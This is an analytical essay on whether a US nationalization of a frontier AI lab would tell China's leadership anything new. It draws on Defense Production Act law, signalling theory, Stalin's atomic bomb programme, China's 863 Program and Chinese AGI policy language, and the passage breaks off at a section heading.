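# Whether nationalizing a US frontier AI lab would tell Beijing anything new

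## What a takeover is, and how it could inform a rival

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the US government took control of one, Beijing (meaning China's top leadership and the ministries that advise it) would have to decide what the takeover meant. Beijing might learn little from it, because it already ranks AI as a strategic priority, faces US chip controls and treats American labs as arms of the state. Or the takeover might change what Beijing believes about how soon Washington expects decisive AI, what Washington intends and how far the technology has been militarized.

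### Degrees of state control

"Nationalization", the usual word for what might happen, is too narrow. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* emphasizes who holds the models, who may release them and who has the last word on their use, with formal seizure only at the far end of a continuum. A takeover, in this sense, is any act that gives the US government the final say over a lab's models, staff or computing power against or without the owners' wishes. It becomes nationalization when the state also becomes the owner. In soft nationalization, state influence grows gradually through contracts, testing, reporting rules or shareholdings while the lab stays privately run.

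Reporting rules are the mildest form. A 2023 order by President Biden, since rescinded, required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. An executive order of June 2026 went further in one respect by creating a voluntary 30-day channel through which labs can show the government new models before release. The Cairo Review expects conditions on deployment next, followed by classified development work and government priority over hardware. It thinks outright nationalization would become a serious option only in a crisis or if Washington found all these measures inadequate.

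Compulsion falls between soft influence and ownership, and its main legal tool is the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. Title I covers orders to firms, Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII includes the power to demand information, which Biden used in 2023.

Title I of the Defense Production Act is the part relevant to a takeover, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, identifies two powers in it. One lets the government put its orders ahead of a firm's other orders, and the Pentagon uses it routinely for both software and hardware. The other lets the president make a firm accept a contract and allocate its services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Presidents have hardly used this allocation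 power since the Korean War, and its reach into AI is uncertain. Officials who demand an existing model without the developer's usage restrictions can argue that they want the same product on new terms. Demanding that the lab retrain the model to remove its refusals is closer to ordering a new product, and the regulations by default let a firm decline orders for things it does not supply. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment, on the theory that a developer's training choices are a form of expression. The courts have not had to settle any of this, although the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026.

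Even a broad reading of Title I would not let the government take ownership of a lab. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president who wanted the government to own a lab would need some other authority or a new statute. A compelled contract could still amount to a takeover if it gave officials final say over how the lab trains and deploys its models, but not if it only put the government's orders ahead of other customers'.

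The law also requires the president to give reasons. Under Title I, he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Beijing could read whatever the president put on record. Congress has kept the Act in force through short renewals. Its main powers were due to lapse on September 30, 2026, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its August draft of a stopgap spending law. The president signed the stopgap in early September (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026).

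As of December 2026, the US government has not nationalized any frontier lab, so every claim about how Beijing would react to a takeover is an inference.

### Three beliefs a takeover might change

Timelines are estimates of how soon AI of decisive economic or military importance will arrive. A takeover would inform Beijing's timelines only indirectly. Beijing would see that American officials had acted, might infer that they expected decisive AI soon, and would then have to judge whether they were right. The officials' alarm would be some evidence if they had worked with unreleased models under classified arrangements, but very little if they had panicked over a news story.

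US intentions towards China are a separate matter. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), political scientist Yarhi-Milo's study of how leaders judge their adversaries, defines a state's political intentions as its plans with regard to the status quo. Expansionist states are determined to extend their power, opportunistic states want more power but act only when they would lose little by it, and status quo states want to keep their relative position. Any of the three could seize a lab. An expansionist US government might do it to build a lasting advantage over China, and a status quo government might do it because it feared losing control of a dangerous model at home.

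The last belief concerns the military character of advanced AI. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that a civilian model costs little to repurpose for military work, so outsiders struggle to work out why a state is developing it. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied misperception between states, thought this kind of ambiguity was dangerous. In his account of the security dilemma, where one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, the danger eases when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A takeover might clear up some of the ambiguity about AI by suggesting a military purpose, which would alarm a rival. Much would depend on which part of the government took charge, since a lab under the Pentagon would look more military than one under the Commerce Department.

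A takeover could change one of these beliefs without changing the others, depending on its cause. The Cairo Review lists several possible triggers, including a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Beijing would learn mostly about timelines from a takeover after a model crossed a danger threshold. One that followed a quarrel over military access would confirm that the armed forces want the technology, but would leave open whether anyone in Washington thinks AGI (AI that matches people across nearly all mental work) is near. If a Chinese breakthrough came first, Beijing would have good reason to think the takeover was about China. The government might also step in because a lab was about to fail and bankrupt its creditors, in which case Beijing would learn little about any of the three.

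### When an event is news

Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence ought to change a belief, makes it possible to be more exact about "learning little". It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a belief is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds are the observer's prior, or how probable the belief seemed before the event. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the event if the belief is true, divided by its probability if the belief is false. The further the ratio is from 1, the more the observer should learn from the event.

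Beijing could learn little from a takeover for two reasons. First, it may already be almost certain that Washington means to use AI to hold China down. A takeover may be much more likely if that is true than if it is not, which would raise the odds, but the probability was already close to 1 and can hardly increase. Second, Beijing may have no settled view but think Washington would have seized the lab whatever its intentions toward China, for instance to prevent a bankruptcy. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the odds barely change.

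Chinese leaders could be sure of American hostility and still have only a vague idea of when American officials expect AGI. People who expect a takeover to tell Beijing nothing mostly rely on Chinese leaders already being nearly certain of what it would reveal, and that has to be true of each belief separately.

The ratio also depends on what the observer has already seen. If Washington spent a year publicly increasing its control over a lab, through hearings, a new statute and a court fight, Beijing would adjust its view along the way and learn less from the takeover itself. If Beijing thinks a government that expected decisive AI would seize the labs, it should also treat each year without a seizure as weak evidence that Washington doesn't expect decisive AI.

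Different observers could reasonably compute different ratios. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of diversionary war, the idea that leaders pick foreign quarrels to distract from trouble at home. An official who believes in it will treat unrest in a rival country as a warning, while a colleague who doesn't will ignore the unrest. Similarly, a takeover's value as evidence would depend on Beijing's theory of how the American state deals with its companies. Jervis argued in 1968 that observers' theories influence how they interpret data more strongly when the data are ambiguous, and the motives behind a takeover would probably be very ambiguous.

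### Costly signals and cheap talk

Governments often want to mislead each other, so a careful observer asks how easily an act could be faked. Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguishes signals from indices. As Snyder summarizes it in *Robert Jervis*, signals are easily made statements by which a government conveys its intentions, while indices are behaviour too burdensome, or too much a part of what the government is, to fake. Scholars now usually speak of cheap talk and costly signals. An observer cannot tell from cheap talk whether a government's plans are harmless or hostile, because a government with either kind of plan can offer the same reassurances just as easily.

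*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) shows that threats can convey information even when making them does the sender no direct harm, because a threat may damage relations well beyond the issue at hand. A government that cares little about the issue has reason not to run that risk.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) gives the standard account of costly signals and describes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public commitment and will suffer at home if they break it. They sink costs when they take a step that is expensive up front, such as mobilizing troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying hands, even though this raises the risk of war. He acknowledged the puzzle that the model's logic against bluffing does not seem to operate in every real case.

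Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more kinds of cost: installment costs, which a government commits itself to incur later, and reducible costs, which it incurs at once but can recover if it follows through. He notes that real acts usually mix the types. Building a nuclear base abroad, for example, incurs a sunk cost, and maintaining it adds installment costs. In Quek's experiments, low-cost signals were mostly no more credible than free ones, while high-cost signals were much more credible. Only reducible costs increased credibility at both levels. If governments respond in the same way, a series of small steps towards soft nationalization might make little impression, while a takeover might make a large one.

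A takeover would be expensive, and the government would face compensation claims, litigation and constitutional challenges. It might also damage the lab. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, describes a scenario in which government pressure drives out a few senior researchers, forces reorganizations, frightens investors and slows each new model, until Washington controls a company that is no longer at the frontier. This is a thought experiment, but the mechanism is plausible because researchers can change employers easily and many of the best are already rich.

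The theory only partly applies to this case. A cost works as a signal if the sender foresees it, but in jhallard's scenario the officials who cause the early damage can't see it. If Beijing thought Washington hadn't foreseen the damage, it would have little reason to take it as a sign of resolve. Fearon's signals are also meant to make a rival believe a threat, whereas a government that seized a lab would mainly want the lab. That makes a takeover closer to one of Jervis's indices, and in one way more believable, because Washington would have little reason to stage it for Beijing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly notes in its work on AI signalling that governments and companies send some signals without meaning to, and that others misread them.

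The larger difficulty is that a government's sacrifices show how much it wanted something, but not why. Washington might make the same sacrifices to take over a lab whether it feared an accident or wanted dominance. From the sacrifices alone, Beijing could infer only that American officials think frontier AI is very important. To infer their intent, it would have to look at what came with the takeover, such as who ran the lab afterwards and whether Washington offered talks.

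Leaders also may not attend to costly signals in the way the theory recommends. Yarhi-Milo tested this on American assessments of the Soviet Union under Carter and Reagan and on British assessments of Nazi Germany. She found that leaders often passed over costly actions and gave more weight to vivid information, above all their own impressions of the other side's leaders, while intelligence agencies concentrated on the adversary's weapons. Leaders who began with a hawkish view tended to discount even costly reassurance and to notice acts that fitted what they already thought. Her observers were American and British, so it is only a reasonable guess that the findings apply to Beijing. If they do, a takeover would get plenty of attention because it is dramatic as well as costly, and the officials most suspicious of Washington would find it the easiest to interpret. Jervis similarly held that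 leaders tend to overestimate how much their opponents intend the harm they do, and to underestimate how much those opponents are reacting to them.

### Acting differently without believing anything new

A government can change course after an event without changing its beliefs. Leaders do little about many of the things they believe because other business is more urgent. Chinese officials might have thought for years that Washington would one day treat frontier AI as a weapon, and still have left the matter to a ministry with a modest budget. A takeover could bring it to the top leadership's attention within a week, even if it didn't change officials' view of Washington's intentions at all. Officials who had been refused money before would have a new argument for it, and their opponents would find it harder to ask for delay.

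A takeover could also inform a rival by creating common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and can no longer pretend otherwise. Both governments may privately regard the American labs as part of the US security apparatus but find it convenient to keep calling them private companies. China can then deal with the firms without dealing with the American state, and neither government has to answer for everything a lab does. An open seizure would end that. Even if Beijing learned nothing new about the labs, it would know that Washington, the Chinese public and every third country had seen the same fact and expected a response. Because the effect depends on publicity, a secret order giving the same officials the same control would not create common knowledge, though it could still change Beijing's beliefs if Chinese intelligence discovered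 it.

This makes it harder to infer beliefs from behaviour. If China doubled its AI spending after a takeover, the increase could equally mean that Beijing now expected advanced AI sooner or that it had finally given priority to beliefs it already held.

### What outsiders can know about Beijing

To estimate what Beijing would learn, we need to know what it believes now, and the evidence for that is thin. Official plans are the most authoritative source. The Cairo Review draws on several of their set phrases, including "AI Plus", the policy of spreading AI through industry, services and government, and "self-reliant and controllable", which means less dependence on foreign technology and systems that the state can govern. Such plans are good evidence of what the leadership wants officials to do but poor evidence of what it thinks Washington is doing, because their drafters write to direct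 a bureaucracy and know that foreigners will read the result. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a translated sentence may sound far more ambitious than its author intended.

Essays by ministers are more informative, because a minister who argues for a policy has to give reasons. But senior officials publish within an approved line and have careers to protect, so they risk nothing by agreeing with that line. The most informative passages depart from it or add something it does not require. Complaints to foreigners need similarly careful reading. Yarhi-Milo reports that Chinese officials in the Obama years regarded US policy as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth". The remark suggests that suspicion of American motives is older than the chip controls, although officials may also voice such grievances to gain an advantage in a negotiation.

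Budgets come closest to an index, since money spent on computing centres can't be spent on anything else. But spending is better evidence of a government's priorities than of its beliefs, and a government may invest heavily in AI for economic growth without expecting AGI or a confrontation. The totals are also hard to establish, because much of the money passes through state-owned companies, local governments and private firms, and China publishes little detail about its military spending.

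Commentary by Chinese scholars and analysts is the most plentiful evidence of the leadership's views, but the least direct. An essay in the Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's safety commitments stand in the way of national security. That is useful evidence of what the analysts think, but inferring the leadership's views from it is always a guess. Some such analysts advise ministries, others have no access to them, and censorship removes some opinions from both groups. The essay's own statements about how Beijing is likely to interpret American actions are an outside analyst's judgement and should be weighed as such.

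Yarhi-Milo could read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports for her three cases, and could interview people who had taken part. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership has comparable evidence of what the leadership thinks about American AI.

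## Two earlier cases: Stalin and the atomic bomb, China and Reagan's missile defence plan

In two earlier cases, historians can compare what a rival government knew with what it then did. Stalin's spies told him about the Anglo-American atomic bomb project years before the United States used a bomb, but he made a Soviet bomb his top priority only after Hiroshima. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader in the 1980s, approved a large technology programme three years after President Reagan announced a plan for missile defence. The evidence is much better for the Soviet case, because Russia has opened many of the relevant archives since the Cold War.

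### What Moscow knew by 1942

Soviet physicists worked out without spies that a uranium bomb might be possible. The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), describes their early work in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton published papers on nuclear chain reactions in 1939 and 1940, and later calculated that an explosive reaction would need about 10 kilograms of material. They relied on a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain who had wondered whether to publish it. Germany invaded in June 1941, before they could publish their result, and the work stopped. Moscow still assumed that nobody could build a bomb in the foreseeable future, and Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* credits secret intelligence with changing that assumption.

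The most important intelligence came from Britain. In July 1941 the MAUD committee, a group of six physicists advising the British government, concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb and that the work might take two or three years. A Soviet agent, almost certainly John Cairncross of the Cambridge Five spy ring, passed on the committee's report, which reached Moscow in October. Nobody there acted on it, because the German army was closing in on the capital and a weapon that might exist in three years could not help stop it. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and much of Soviet intelligence, also suspected a trap because the Cambridge spies' material seemed too good.

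If Beria thought the British would plant such a document whether or not they were building a bomb, its likelihood ratio for him was close to 1, however accurate it was.

Georgy Flerov was a nuclear physicist who had discovered spontaneous fission with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* recounts how, as a lieutenant in an air reconnaissance squadron, he kept trying to follow uranium research and noticed that foreign journals had stopped printing it. Without any secret documents, he correctly inferred that governments had classified the work because they were trying to build a bomb. He wrote to senior scientists and officials, and in April 1942 to Stalin.

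The inference was good but not certain. Soviet physicists had dropped fission research for ordinary war work, and their Western colleagues might have done the same, which may help explain why Flerov had trouble persuading anyone. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books in 1995, thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference to Stalin, since Soviet intelligence was also reporting on British and German work.

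On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed a directive drafted by Abram Ioffe, a senior physicist. The directive, held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), required the Academy of Sciences to resume fission research, set up a special laboratory and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Historians disagree about what prompted Stalin to sign it. David Holloway stresses information about German work, which arrived by a separate route. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a scholarly review of his book, credits Beria with first drawing Stalin's attention to the American and British plans, in early 1942. The reviewer also objects to Holloway's premise that Stalin made every key decision himself. On either account, the Soviet leadership took the possibility of a bomb seriously almost three years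 before Hiroshima.

### Three years of low priority

The wartime project stayed small. Stalin's government put Igor Kurchatov, a physicist from Leningrad, in charge, and he doubted whether it was the right use of his time in a war. Late in 1942 he read the MAUD report and told his superiors that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. He then struggled to find staff and uranium. In September 1944 he wrote to Beria, describing the work abroad as "colossal" and the Soviet situation as "completely unsatisfactory", and asked for an effort that matched the country's importance.

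Beria took over the project from Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, at the end of 1944, and work began to speed up. Even so, in May 1945 he and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people at Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. Holloway estimates that the whole project had about 1,000 people at the time, perhaps fewer.

Meanwhile the intelligence became very detailed. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist working at Los Alamos, warned Moscow about a problem with plutonium that Soviet scientists could not have discovered, because they had none to test. In June 1945 he gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Other agents reported that the Americans would test a plutonium device on about 10 July and expected a yield of 5 kilotons. Holloway has seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan.

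### Potsdam and the Special Committee

The test took place on 16 July. Eight days later, at the Potsdam conference, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Witnesses disagreed about Stalin's reply. Truman remembered him saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan, the British foreign secretary Anthony Eden heard him say thank you, and Stalin's interpreter recalled only a nod. Three senior Soviet figures who were there, Georgy Zhukov, Molotov and Andrei Gromyko, wrote in their memoirs that Stalin then talked of speeding up the Soviet project. Peierls heard a similar story from a Russian historian who had attended as a junior official, but gave it little weight because the man's book contained serious errors.

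Stalin's military planning suggests that Truman's private remark at Potsdam and good intelligence were not enough to change his priorities before Hiroshima. He meant to attack Japan on 10 August, and Roosevelt and Churchill had promised him territory for doing so. He could have lost that territory if the bomb ended the war early, yet he kept the date after Potsdam and brought the attack forward by 48 hours only after the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. If he did order the Soviet bomb project sped up at Potsdam, that would suggest the remark and the intelligence were enough and that Hiroshima matters less. Holloway, however, thinks that Stalin knew all about the bomb when Truman spoke to him and that its use still surprised him.

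On 20 August 1945 Stalin signed a decree creating a Special Committee to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 he had asked whether one was possible. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945) lists nine members under Beria, including two physicists, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. The committee had its own account at the State Bank and controlled a new directorate that would run the laboratories and factories. No outside body could interfere with the directorate or ask about its work without special permission. Stalin released the munitions commissar from his post to run it, and told Beria to collect more foreign intelligence on uranium and atomic bombs.

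In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense. More than 600,000 people worked on the project in some way by 1951, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium, compared with a thousand people in early 1945. That increase exaggerates Stalin's change of mind, because any bomb project needs miners and builders once it leaves the laboratory. But in August 1945 Soviet officials had not prospected for uranium and did not know where they would get it. If Soviet leaders had been serious about building a bomb, they would probably have looked for uranium before then.

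### Why Hiroshima made a difference

Hiroshima did more than make the American bomb public, which weakens the conclusion that Stalin already believed in the bomb and gave it priority only when the whole world knew about it.

The bombing of Japan showed Moscow that the bomb worked. Before the summer of 1945 the Soviet Union could have spent a fortune on a device that failed, and Peierls listed knowing that the bomb would work among the advantages Kurchatov's team had. The bomb was also more powerful than Moscow had expected, since the July test yielded more than four times the 5 kilotons given in the agents' reports. Beria had less reason to fear that those reports had been planted once a weapon of the kind they described had destroyed a city, although Khariton and his colleagues still checked Fuchs's design for themselves.

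The end of the war also freed resources. Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov write in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project* that building a bomb quickly required mobilizing the whole country, whose resources had until then gone entirely into defeating Germany and its allies. The dates allow only a rough test of this explanation. Germany surrendered in early May, and the request for 400 people came that same month, so peace in Europe did not immediately produce a crash programme. But the Soviet Union was moving half a million troops east to fight Japan, which announced its surrender only five days before Stalin's decree. The end of the fighting probably explains why Stalin had the resources for the programme, but not why a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people made an atomic bomb its top priority.

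Goncharov and colleagues note that some observers also saw the bombing as evidence of American intentions, a sign that the United States would use the weapon again. Stalin did not expect war soon. He was demobilizing his army and thought the next great conflict might come in twenty or thirty years. According to Holloway, his immediate fear was "atomic diplomacy", in which Washington would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement.

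Publicity matters most to this fear, because a bomb gives a government little leverage over others until they know it exists. In public, Stalin acted unimpressed, telling the journalist Alexander Werth in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. But his crash programme was top secret, so he cannot have meant it as a display of resolve. Public knowledge of the American bomb explains his diplomacy better than it explains the programme, although he wanted a Soviet bomb partly to cancel the advantage Washington had gained.

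The Americans did little to change Stalin's mind. Holloway finds that the two governments had no substantive discussion of the bomb from Hiroshima until UN negotiations began in June 1946. When Washington proposed international control of atomic energy, Stalin suspected it of trying to make its monopoly permanent. Holloway thinks Truman would have done better at Potsdam to tell Stalin plainly about the bomb, even though Stalin already knew, and to say that the two countries would have to discuss it after the war. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, and concedes that telling him might have sounded like a threat. Still, his argument implies that a government can affect a rival's view of its intentions by admitting something the rival has already discovered.

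### The hydrogen bomb, announced before it existed

Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb is a better test of the effect of publicity. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop this far more powerful weapon. Nobody had yet built one, and the Soviet Union was not emerging from a war.

Moscow had been following the subject for years. Goncharov, in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996), reports that Soviet spies began sending information about an American "superbomb" in 1945. That October the London *Times* reported a physicist's claim that a bomb a hundred times more powerful than those used on Japan was now possible. Beria had an envoy question the Danish physicist Niels Bohr about it, and Bohr said the idea was unreal. Soviet theorists kept studying the problem on a small scale. In March 1948 Fuchs handed over a detailed description of an American design,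 which Stalin, Molotov and Beria received in translation on 20 April. By 10 June the Council of Ministers had ordered the weapons laboratory to investigate a hydrogen bomb and had set up a second group of theorists, which included Andrei Sakharov.

Secret intelligence was therefore enough to start an official research effort, but not to make it urgent. In the summer of 1949 the leading physicists recommended going ahead, but Beria, preoccupied with the first Soviet atomic test, did nothing. He acted as soon as Truman made his announcement. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, the Special Committee discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's directive, and on 26 February the Council of Ministers ordered work on two designs. It set a target of 1954 for a one-megaton bomb. In Holloway's account, Beria told Stalin that the weapon would be difficult and expensive but that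 the Soviet Union needed it because the Americans would have it.

This is good evidence that a public announcement can speed up a programme that secret reports have only started, but other factors may have contributed. The Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which gave Beria's scientists more time and the fission device needed to set off a hydrogen bomb. Beria might have approved the project in 1950 whatever Truman said. By announcing a decision to build the weapon, Truman also revealed much more about American plans than Fuchs had by describing theoretical studies. When Fuchs met his Soviet contact in September 1947, he did not know whether the Americans had begun practical work.

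The public announcement seems to have ended a delay, but it was not the only thing that spurred Moscow on. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), says that Fuchs's information, Truman's decision and the American tests of 1952 and 1954 all made the Soviet effort more urgent.

### Reagan's speech and Deng's 863 Program

On 23 March 1983 Reagan proposed a research programme to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". China had an obvious military reason to worry, because a shield that the large Soviet missile force could overwhelm might still stop China's much smaller one.

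China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* describes a meeting at which Chinese scientists discussed Star Wars together with the future of China's own space industry. Ren Xinmin, one of the country's most influential space scientists, argued there that China must have a crewed space programme and a space station, and warned that it would fall further behind the other space powers if it delayed. Ren used an American defence plan to argue for something he and his colleagues would want anyway.

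On 3 March 1986 four senior scientists made a broader case in a letter to Deng, urging China to keep up with foreign work on strategic technologies. They were Wang Daheng, an expert in optics; Wang Ganchang, a nuclear physicist who had worked on China's bomb; Yang Jiachi, a specialist in satellite control; and Chen Fangyun, a radio engineer. On 5 March Deng wrote on the letter that the matter needed a quick decision. Experts and officials spent several months working out the details, and the leadership approved the plan that November. It was called the 863 Program, after the year and month of the letter.

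The programme covered biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. Its aim, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research (2024), was to "leapfrog" in strategic technologies. Accounts often put the budget at 10 billion yuan, and some imply that the state provided all of it in 1986. The online encyclopedia article *Program 863* gives about 11 billion yuan over three five-year plans. Neither figure is well documented, but if the second is roughly right, spending averaged less than a billion yuan a year. Deng decided quickly, but the programme he approved was much smaller than Stalin's atomic project.

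Reagan had announced SDI on television three years before the letter, so Deng must already have known it existed. But the letter might have changed his view of what SDI meant. Politicians could easily have seen a missile shield as a problem for China's nuclear forces. The four scientists were qualified to tell him that the same research might also put the United States further ahead in computing, lasers and materials, and that China would find it hard to catch up later, which may have been new to him.

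The scientists more likely gave Deng a good argument for something he already favoured. Chinese leaders had been trying to make science serve the economy well before the letter arrived. Beijing Review (1985) printed the Party's decision on reforming the management of science and technology, along with a speech in which Premier Zhao Ziyang called for scientists to support modernization. Deng answered the letter within two days, which also suggests that he needed little persuading. The programme also included biotechnology, which a government worried mainly about American missile defence would have had little reason to fund. China's Ministry of Science and Technology, in its official history, *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, attributes the proposal to global technological competition and praises Deng's strategic vision. The ministry has an interest in making the decision look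 far-sighted, but its explanation fits what the programme funded.

Europe's response to SDI probably strengthened the scientists' case. In April 1985 President François Mitterrand of France proposed Eureka, a joint research programme in civilian high technology, partly because he feared SDI money would widen the American lead. European governments launched it that July. Chinese accounts of the 863 Program commonly mention Eureka alongside SDI. If America's own allies thought they had to respond, Chinese scientists could more easily argue that SDI was the start of a general technology race and not just a quarrel between the superpowers. Eureka also gave them an example of a response that didn't involve building a missile shield. It is uncertain whether Deng gave Eureka any weight, and the reforms of 1985 might well have led to some kind of Chinese programme without either foreign plan.

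The Chinese case is therefore weaker evidence than the Soviet one that an American act can change a rival's beliefs. It is better evidence that such an act can help people inside the rival's system who already want money and attention, and that this help can come late. Reagan's speech had no comparable effect on Chinese research funding in 1983, but became useful once well-placed scientists had turned it into a proposal that Deng could approve.

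In both cases the rival could see that a weapon was involved. The United States had used the atomic bomb in war, and Truman and Reagan each said publicly what they wanted to build. A lab takeover might come with no demonstration and no declared weapon, so Beijing would have to infer any military programme behind it, much as Flerov did when the journals stopped printing papers on uranium. A takeover also would not prove that decisive AI was possible in the way that Hiroshima proved the bomb worked.

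## China's AI plans and its doubts about AGI

Whether nationalizing a US lab would tell Beijing anything new depends on what it already expects from AI. People who think it would tell Beijing little usually start from China's official plans, which show that the leadership has treated AI as a strategic priority since 2017. The plans are much weaker evidence of when Chinese leaders expect AGI, or of what they think of Americans who believe it is close.

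### The 2017 plan and its foreign prompts

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for AI, translated in full in DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). The council called AI a "strategic technology" and set targets for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also wanted AI to strengthen national defence, with military and civilian researchers sharing their results. It admitted that China was behind in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

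Most of the State Council's 2017 AI plan concerns growth and public services, from factories to hospitals and courts. The council measured progress largely by the size of the industry, and set a target of more than 1 trillion yuan for the core AI sector by 2030. Industry size would be an odd measure for a government that expected AI to match people at nearly all mental work by then.

Two victories by AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, may have helped put AI on the leadership's agenda. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, and in May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then the best player in the world. According to a New York Times report cited by Quartz, two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI thought the victories played a role in the plan. The council finished its text on 8 July, only weeks after Ke lost, so the 2016 match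 had more time to influence it.

The other development was a set of AI reports that the Obama White House published in October 2016. The State Council wrote, without naming these reports, that the major developed countries were making AI a major strategy for competitiveness and national security and were issuing more plans for it. It gave this as a reason for China to plan at the national level too. The American reports fit that description, but so would other countries' plans.

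China was also having an AI boom by then. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes investors busy meeting chatbot start-ups and advertisements in the Shanghai metro for English lessons taught by AI, so the council might have written a plan without any foreign prompting. If the White House reports did influence the plan, Beijing has once already taken US government interest in AI as a reason to increase its own. But those reports were public and explained their purpose, whereas the US government might not explain the purpose of a takeover.

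### A term with two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). The last two words mean "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" in the sense of "for general use". The phrase can refer to a machine as capable as a person or to a program that does many different jobs, as any modern chatbot does. The State Council used it in 2017 when describing a topic for mathematical research. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, says it was safe to translate the term as "general-purpose AI" at that time.

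In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". In 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, presented the two readings as a debate between an imagined believer and sceptic. The believer argues that everyone was talking about AGI that spring, so the leaders must have discussed human-level machines. The sceptic replies that Party newspapers usually clarify major announcements afterwards, and that a *People's Daily* op-ed a couple of months later contrasted *tongyong* AI with specialized AI and described it as still in its early stages. The industry ministry then listed the term alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots as a heading in a funding round, and the projects under it included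 data centres with just 1,024 graphics chips. The sceptic has the better evidence, because the op-ed and the funding round show how officials understood the phrase, while the believer has to guess what the Politburo discussed.

The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 is more ambitious about the economy. It sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 and promises a "revolutionary leap in productive forces". The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* treats the plan as making AGI a national benchmark. Yet the phrases it quotes from the plan are about AI agents, scientific models and an "intelligent economy", and none contains the Chinese term for AGI.

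In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the planners told officials to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" and, in the next sentence, to promote "general-purpose large models" (*tongyong da moxing*). Qian argues convincingly that the planners can hardly have meant general-purpose AI by the first phrase, because they gave general-purpose models a separate sentence. In January 2026, the *People's Daily* had already printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence"), a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Peng and Zeng, 2026). The conversation also treated AGI and superintelligence as separate subjects.

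"Explore" is still a cautious verb. The city of Beijing used almost the same phrase in 2023, in measures that also covered medicine, finance and self-driving cars. Qian adds that the national plan's executive summary does not mention AGI.

### Pursuing AGI and expecting it soon

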